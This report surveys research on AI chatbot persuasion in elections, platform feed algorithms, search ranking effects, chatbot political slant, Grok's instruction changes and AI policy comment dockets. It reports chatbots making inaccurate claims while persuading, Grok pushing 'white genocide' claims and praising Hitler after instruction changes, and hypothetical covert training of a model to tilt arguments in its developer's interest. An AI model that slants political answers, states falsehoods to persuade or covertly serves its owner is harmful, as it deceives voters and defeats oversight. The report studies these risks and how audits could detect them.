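*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. When Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote that day, those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. This gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for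 opposing candidates. Compared with participants' own earlier answers, the pro-Harris chatbot gained Harris 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot gained Trump 1.4. These before-and-after changes were not compared with a neutral group, so they may partly reflect politeness towards the researchers.

The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada, the chatbots gained the Liberal leader Mark Carney 5 points and his Conservative rival Pierre Poilievre about 7. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, chatbots changed support by more than 10 points on the 100-point scale. The effects of advertising vary between contests in the same way, so chatbots would probably help an industry most in the contests where its advertising already works best.

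Talking to a chatbot on their own side also raised Trump and Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. In Canada, there was no clear effect on supporters overall.

When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no clear difference to votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although all of them were told to stick to the facts.

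### Chatbots against advertisements and skilled people

A chatbot's effect in a survey means little unless we know how well a campaign's existing methods would do in the same survey. Chen and colleagues made that comparison in August 2025. Some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Others talked to a chatbot that argued the same thing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

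The video's effect suggests that the survey setting may exaggerate persuasion, since advertisements moved presidential vote choice by only 0.7 points in experiments by Coppock and his colleagues. People in a survey seem to change their minds easily about a policy they have rarely considered, so the ratio of the chatbot's effect to the video's, about 1.5 to 1, is more informative than either effect alone. The ratio also overstates the chatbot's advantage per minute, because a conversation takes much longer than the video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9, but the researchers adjusted the video's figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had stopped the video from playing.

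*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. Participants chatted by text about a British policy question without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win up to £1,000.

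| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

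Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions in these experiments, the number of claims predicted the persuasion effect very closely.

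This experiment is the best evidence for the information-density account because the researchers changed the AI's output instead of only observing it. But they changed its speed and length together, so the result can't show which one mattered. Fast, long messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. The result suggests that the AI was no better than a good debater at choosing what to say.

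People typed to each other in this experiment, whereas canvassers usually talk. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, fairly close to the AI's 294. The AI's lead might therefore be much smaller against a doorstep canvasser, although an AI with a voice could speak too.

The gains had mostly worn off when the researchers asked the participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

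### Persuading people to act

In the last experiment of that series, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with an AI to raise money for the charity. After the conversation, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

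In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested with 14,779 British adults whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive emails. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with discussing something neutral.

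The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing of eight strategies, at 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies reached 23.7. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. A weak link could still exist, since all the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a link hard to detect.

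The chatbots got most of the extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. This matters for political influence because interest groups often need to show politicians that their supporters care, which doesn't require converting anyone. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and it is unclear whether a chatbot could also get people to attend a meeting or change their vote.

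### Why the effects could be smaller in a real campaign

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and received payment. A voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign's chatbot can ignore it, and the people most willing to reply may already support the candidate. The chatbot would then have few minds to change, although it could still encourage them to vote.

Real voters also hear from both sides, but the experiments mostly exposed each person to one side of a question, so they can't show what happens when a second chatbot answers the first. If rival campaigns had similar tools and reached similar numbers of people, their effects would largely cancel out. In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots had similar effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

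Voters may resent campaigns that use AI to contact them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. People rated contact by an AI as less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points on a 7-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by about half a point in both countries.

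The AI did not make people less willing to take part. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted relatively well to the idea of talking to an AI, so a chatbot might reach some voters who would turn away a canvasser. However, the participants only imagined the contact, and what people say they would do with a campaign text is weak evidence of what they actually do. Knowing that the persuader is an AI does not remove its effect. Participants in the election experiments knew, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that an AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted.

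Reach may be the most important limit. Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg studies, argues that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital campaigns. Some messages reach thousands of times as many people as others, but messages differ far less in how much they persuade each person. If he is right, doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would matter less than getting ten times as many people to talk to it.

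### From the laboratory to the ballot

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The number of votes a chatbot gains is

voters × share who complete a conversation × shift in vote choice × share of the shift that lasts until election day.

Suppose a state has 5 million voters, all of whom will vote. A campaign's chatbot completes a conversation with 2% of them, or 100,000 people. It shifts the votes of 3 in every 100, and a third of the effect lasts. That initial shift is a little larger than either chatbot achieved in the American election experiment. The campaign gains 100,000 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 1,000 votes, or 0.02% of the electorate. If all 1,000 voters switched from the rival candidate, the gap between the candidates would change by 2,000 votes.

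| Share who complete a conversation | Conversations | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 2% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |

At 2%, a chatbot twice as persuasive would gain 2,000 votes, far fewer than the original would gain at 40%. The gain also depends on timing. If the conversations took place in the last few days before the election and little of the effect wore off, the campaign would gain close to 3,000 votes. If they took place ten months earlier and 14% of the effect lasted, as in the follow-up to the debater study, it would gain about 420. None of these figures accounts for a rival doing the same.

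A campaign would also compare the chatbot's cost with that of television advertising, which Sides and colleagues estimate at about $200 per extra vote in a Senate race. At that price, 1,000 votes are worth $200,000, so the chatbot is the better buy only if each completed conversation costs less than $2. The computing should cost far less than that, and most of the cost is in finding someone willing to talk. In the debater study, participants earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute chat. A campaign that had to pay voters at that rate would do better to buy television time.

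A small gain matters more in a close primary, but turnout there is low, so there are fewer people to reach.

### Campaigns' own use of chatbots in 2026

American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. Hackenburg and his co-authors on the debater study write that campaigns reportedly now use AI for some of these conversations, citing a July 2026 NPR report and a case study by the company Convos about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

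Neither source is a substitute for a randomised trial. A company's case study can show that a chatbot won votes only if the company left a random group of voters uncontacted and published how they compared with the voters it contacted. It is unclear whether any campaign did this in 2026. The test would be cheap, because a campaign that texts a million people could leave out 100,000 of them at random, then compare the two groups' turnout and ask people in both how they voted.

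US law limits how many voters a campaign can reach with AI phone calls. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller that could hold a conversation and told voters it was an AI. In February 2024, after a faked recording of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls. A campaign therefore generally needs a person's consent before an AI calls their mobile phone.

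### When persuasion becomes capture

A campaign that wins votes with a chatbot has political influence, just as one that uses leaflets does. Capture becomes a risk when one interest can keep influencing voters and its opponents can't respond. In the debater study, Hackenburg et al. describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence like this.

The evidence so far suggests that rival campaigns could have similarly persuasive AI systems, although powerful groups might have much better ones than their opponents. In the experiment on college tuition, the most persuasive of the four chatbots moved 22.4% of people and the least persuasive moved 18.8%, and all four moved more people than the video. With the right training, small models that anyone can download also became much more persuasive. Cheap persuasion might help a poor campaign group compete with a rich one. A lasting advantage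 would probably require a developer to keep a far more persuasive system for itself or its allies and to have a way of reaching voters with it.

Alternatively, every side may depend on the same supplier. Suppose a state is voting on a ballot measure that would make AI companies pay for harm their products cause, and both campaigns use one company's model. The company trains the model to make 20 checkable claims per conversation when it argues against the measure and 12 when it argues in favour. At 0.3 points per claim, this gives opponents a 2.4-point advantage on the agreement scale. Neither campaign would notice this from its own conversations, and giving both equal access to the model would not remove the advantage.

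Outsiders could detect such a tilt by having the model argue both sides many times and counting its claims, errors and refusals. A difference between the sides would not prove intent. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more errors than those arguing for left-wing candidates, but nobody has shown that a company wanted this. Evidence of intent would have to come from the company's instructions to the model, its training records or its staff.

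The public harm would be easier to establish if the chatbot had won votes with false claims, but voters are unlikely to notice such claims. In the debater study, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. So an investigator would need the transcripts, which the campaign or its supplier would normally hold.

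## Studies of platforms and chatbots whose owners control what people see

A campaign with a persuasive chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it, but a platform's owner already has an audience. The owner can change the order of posts in a feed, the default settings, or the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, and the change can reach every user within hours. In February 2024, Meta stopped Instagram from recommending political posts by accounts a user did not follow, unless the user turned the recommendations back on. It reversed the policy in January 2025. Neither change required Meta to buy an advertisement or report any spending.

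### One message to 61 million people

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook placed a reminder to vote at the top of American users' feeds. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided the users into three groups. About 60 million saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had already clicked a button saying that they had voted, 611,000 saw it without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. Among the 6.3 million users whom the researchers matched to public voting records, turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher for those who saw the pictures than for those who saw no reminder. The reminder without pictures had no effect on turnout.

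Bond and his co-authors estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people who saw it and 280,000 from their close friends. The estimate for close friends is less certain. Each close friend who got the reminder seemed to make a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, but in the researchers' simulations chance alone could produce an effect of up to 0.174 points.

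*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experiment raised turnout again in the 2012 presidential election, with an estimated direct effect of 0.24 percentage points and a total of 270,000 additional votes. Before the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.17 points, which could have been due to chance.

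These effects are large for the effort they took, compared with advertising. The 2020 social media campaign against Trump ran advertisements for eight months and raised turnout among Biden-leaning voters by about as much as Facebook's single message did in 2010.

Facebook showed its reminder to supporters of both parties. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned in 2014 of "digital gerrymandering", in which a platform would remind only the voters it wanted at the polls. Suppose 2 million users in a state seem to favour the owner's preferred party, and only they see the reminder. If it raises their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, 7,800 more of them vote. If the platform has misjudged the politics of 15% of them, 1,170 of those votes go to the other side, and the net gain is 5,460 votes. That would have decided Florida in 2000, where the margin was 537 votes, but few statewide races are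 so close. Facebook could target a message this way because it has an internal system that predicts each adult American user's political leaning.

### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous, but according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), he also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

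In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Their three-month experiment had samples of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more political content, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, and about half as much uncivil content. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) did not change detectably. In a companion experiment, Guess and his co-authors removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users knew less about the news, but their opinions stayed the same.

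A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced how much content 23,377 people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th.

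### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X's algorithm changed users' opinions, but only when they switched feeds in one direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did not need X's cooperation because in 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of these users had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

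People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views.

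Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones on both. The larger change was that the algorithm replaced posts from news organisations with posts from activists and entertainers. People who switched the algorithm on also started following conservative activists. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order, which may be why switching the algorithm off had no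 effect.

It is unclear whether anyone at X wanted this result. The algorithm favours posts that get many responses, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content in 2016, six years before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it does not show how X treated the 2024 election.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

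The experiments on Facebook and Instagram only switched algorithms off. If an algorithm mainly affects people by changing whom they follow, those experiments began after most of the effect had occurred. The X study is good evidence for this explanation because it found an effect from switching the algorithm on but none from switching it off. However, only 1,206 participants started with the algorithm off, an unusual setting that they had chosen themselves. They were older and better educated than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but they may also have differed in personality, which the researchers did not measure. An experiment that gave new users different feeds from their first day would be a better test.

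Facebook also showed people much less politics than X did. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. An algorithm that mostly reorders non-political posts has little chance to change anyone's politics.

The studies also measured different things. Views about a recent war or court case change more easily than attachment to a party, and most of the Meta studies' outcomes were closer to party attachment. The X study's results on party attachment and affective polarization agree with theirs. Where the outcomes differ, the gap in effect size is small, because the 0.12 shift on X is at the edge of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

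The chronological feed also changed several things at once. It showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content and less incivility, and these changes might have offset each other. Researchers who altered one feature of the feed did find effects on hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension reordered X feeds for a week during the summer of 2024. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic acts. Among 1,256 participants, those who saw far fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder.

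About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and time on the site did not change measurably. An owner could therefore make a change like this without users complaining or leaving. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) also reports that feeds designed by researchers reduced polarization in a field experiment with five alternative ranking methods.

Meta altered the control group's feed in the middle of the chronological-feed experiment, which further complicates the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other Meta data,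 Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Facebook's ordinary algorithm may therefore have limited misinformation less than the experiment suggested.

According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced the emergency changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta says it was open about the changes. A company that can change its algorithm during a study can affect the result, even if it does not intend to mislead anyone.

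None of these experiments measured how much an owner could change opinion if it tried. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be harder to justify ethically, and Piccardi and colleagues increased hostile posts by only 23%. The estimates describe ordinary algorithms and cautious changes to them, so an owner trying to change opinion might have a larger effect.

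### Search results and slanted conversations in the laboratory

Researchers can test deliberate manipulation in the laboratory, though under less realistic conditions. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters a mock search engine to research two candidates. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw those favouring the rival first. In several experiments, Americans chose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia.

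Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, measured as the relative increase in support for the favoured candidate. A rise from 50 to 60 supporters in a group of 100 is a 20% shift, although only 10 people have changed sides. Many participants did not notice the bias.

The main criticism is that the participants, Americans judging Australian politicians, knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no other source of information. Real voters also hear from friends, television and rival campaigns, and many use a search engine to find a site they already know. The shift was only about 10% when Epstein and Robertson ran the experiment with undecided voters during India's 2014 election.

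The experiments are evidence that a search company could influence undecided voters, not that one has done so. In a later study of real Google searches (*Nature*, 2023), Robertson and other colleagues found that users chose to visit more partisan news sites than Google's results showed them.

Chatbots can also shift opinions without being told to persuade anyone. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three models. The Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the change might have occurred if participants had spent the same time thinking about the election on their own.

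In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on little-known issues and to divide a city's budget with a model's help. Some got a neutral model for comparison, and others got one secretly instructed to be liberal or conservative. People tended to move towards the biased model's side, even when it opposed their own party. The sample was small, though, and people are easiest to influence on issues they have never considered. The instructions also produced a stronger slant than an owner who wanted to avoid notice would choose.

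### The changes to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X, so its errors are unusually visible. In February 2025, users found an instruction for it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born there, had repeatedly claimed that white South Africans faced persecution. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, against the company's policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock, according to Engadget's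 *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI did not identify the employee who, it said, had bypassed its review process to change Grok's instructions. Grok described what the instructions had said, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns that chatbots often invent such details. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the change was against the owner's wishes. If xAI's account is true, one employee could change the political answers of a widely used chatbot overnight.

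In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, days after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours.

Musk also changed Grok's answers openly. According to the New York Times' *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of his frequent concerns. The newspaper also put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its published instructions. By July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, though some moved to the left.

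The fertility answer is the best evidence of intent in any of these cases, because Grok's owner, Elon Musk, announced the change himself. It is still not evidence of capture, because nobody has shown that Grok's answers changed a vote or a public decision, and Musk's critics and supporters would disagree about whether the new answers were worse.

### Slant that nobody ordered

In October 2025, a week before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots how to vote. Its *AP warns* (2025) describes a comparison of four chatbots with two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. The chatbots often recommended these two parties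 even to users whose stated preferences fitted a different party.

According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies elections, the authority called this bias clear but not deliberate. The pattern supports that judgement, since no owner would obviously benefit from favouring both the far right and its main left-wing opponent. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the authority's deputy head, Monique Verdier, still saw a threat to fair elections and objected that it was hard to verify how the chatbots worked.

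Chatbots' voting advice probably had little effect in 2025. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Both parties that the chatbots favoured lost seats. The risk would grow if today's younger voters kept the habit and others adopted it.

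American audits have more often found a lean to the left. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers asked the models for neutral answers, the perceived slant shrank. The ratings measure what readers notice, so they would miss a slant that most people share or one that works by leaving out facts.

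Potter and colleagues found that the 18 models they tested preferred the Democratic candidate, and that the preference was stronger after the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That training depends on human judgements of which answers are good, so the raters' politics, or the company's guidelines on harmful content, could contribute to this preference even if nobody intended to influence an election.

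Developers also test their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported results from 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same help from opposite political sides. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic defined even-handedness itself and used AI models, including its own, as judges. It did not rank its own model first, which is mildly reassuring. Newer models have since succeeded all of these, and results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

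An unintended slant can become a deliberate one. Suppose a company learns from an audit that its model makes weaker arguments for AI regulation than against it, and it corrects every other imbalance but leaves that one. The company has then made a choice that serves its interest, even though nobody wrote an instruction to slant the model. The best evidence of such a choice would be a record of which known problems the company fixed and how fast.

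Governments can also press owners to change a slant. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order could make models fairer, or it could give companies that want contracts a reason to produce answers the administration likes.

### What outsiders can measure and what only the owner can see

The cheapest audit is to put the same questions to a chatbot every day. Suppose a model's answers favour a bill 50% of the time, and an auditor collects 1,000 answers on each of two days. Chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about 4.4 points, so a fall to 45% would stand out. With only 100 answers a day, the auditor would miss it. Monthly testing could also miss a change like Grok's in May, which xAI reversed quickly. People noticed that change mainly because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations.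 If a chatbot's answers had changed only slightly, and only when someone asked about South Africa, the change might have escaped attention for weeks.

Even daily tests can miss what a chatbot tells its users. The version that companies sell to programmers may have different instructions from the public app, and an app that remembers its users may answer a real voter differently from a test account. Auditors therefore need volunteers who share their conversations.

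Published instructions make some changes easy to spot, as the comparison of Grok's versions showed. But outsiders have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and it can't reveal a slant from training or a hidden loyalty deliberately trained into the model. Anthropic published Claude's instructions in 2024, before xAI published Grok's, although Neowin claimed xAI was the first large developer to do so.

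Outsiders can study feeds by recording what volunteers see, as the X researchers did, or by running their own experiments with a browser extension. Public view counts are less useful. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from mid-July 2024, which would fit a change in the algorithm in his favour. But Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, just after the attempt on Trump's life, and those events would have drawn more readers to his posts even if the algorithm had not changed.

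Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers have been able since October 2025 to request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they are studying serious risks there, including risks to elections. The European Commission can also demand internal documents, and in January 2025 it ordered X to keep records of future changes to its algorithms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission classifies it as a very large platform or search engine. It gives American researchers no comparable right to data for studying American voters.

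Even with that access, outsiders depend on the owner for the most important evidence. Only the company has complete records of who saw what, the results of its internal experiments, the data and scoring rules behind its training, and staff messages explaining changes. The public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of Meta's 63 emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major algorithm changes consistently. If each disclosure gave the date and purpose of the change, researchers could compare users' feeds and opinions before and after it, and an undisclosed change would be a reason to investigate.

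## Records of comments and letters sent to officials

Comments on American regulations are mostly public, unlike a platform's records of its feed. A researcher can see who told an agency what and whether the regulation's text then changed the way they wanted, but finding out why it changed is much harder.

The record is also incomplete. Companies often talk to an agency before it publishes a proposal, and what they say can determine what the proposal contains. Agencies also issue some rules without asking for public comment. Minovi and Choiniere (2025), in *Access Denied*, counted 182 such rules among roughly 600 final rules that six science agencies issued in the Trump administration's first six months.

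### Who brought evidence to the AI dockets

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington published the most detailed study so far of comments on AI policy. They searched the government's records for terms such as "frontier model" and kept 40 dockets (public files, each on one proposal or request for information) from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

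The agencies had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical campaign letters and supplementary attachments. This left 2,664 comments.

The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extract every footnote, link and reference. To check its work, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations they had marked, depending on the type, and 80% to 82% of what it returned was correct. They used simple rules to sort most citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looked up the rest, and the researchers kept only its high-confidence answers. They checked 623 of these and found three errors.

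A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table compares the other groups with businesses, holding comment length constant.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
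| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from business.

Trade associations often represent the same companies that comment on their own behalf, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

About 56% of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited something their own organisation had produced. Of these, 38 made 55% of all such self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Universities' own papers made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, so the figures don't support Tran and her co-authors' claim that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out in that 64% of their own papers had not been peer reviewed when they cited them, though that share is based on only 117 citations.

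### What this means for information capture

Tran and her co-authors find little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through comments alone, by overwhelming an agency with technical material. In comments of equal length, businesses gave less documented evidence than universities and civil society groups did. This is good evidence against the version of the idea in which officials hear only the companies' research because nobody else supplies any.

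It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which is about the total amount of material an agency has to answer. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that wrote twice as much as a civil society group would cite about as many sources. Holding length constant therefore leaves out part of what worried Wagner. Companies also don't need to cite anything when they describe their own unpublished tests, which is information only they have. The study doesn't address Laffont and Tirole's concern that companies gain from what officials never find out, because a comment file can't show what a company left out.

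The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations and don't know what was on the websites that made up more than half of all citations. They also could not test whether the evidence influenced anyone, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. Their model of evidence types places all 2,664 comments in 26 dockets, not 40, so the results may cover fewer policy questions than a count of 40 dockets would suggest.

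### Whether agencies act on comments

Research on subjects other than AI has compared comments with final rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. In a separate study of 40 rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Yackee found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Olson's theory likewise implies that companies should do best on points few people follow.

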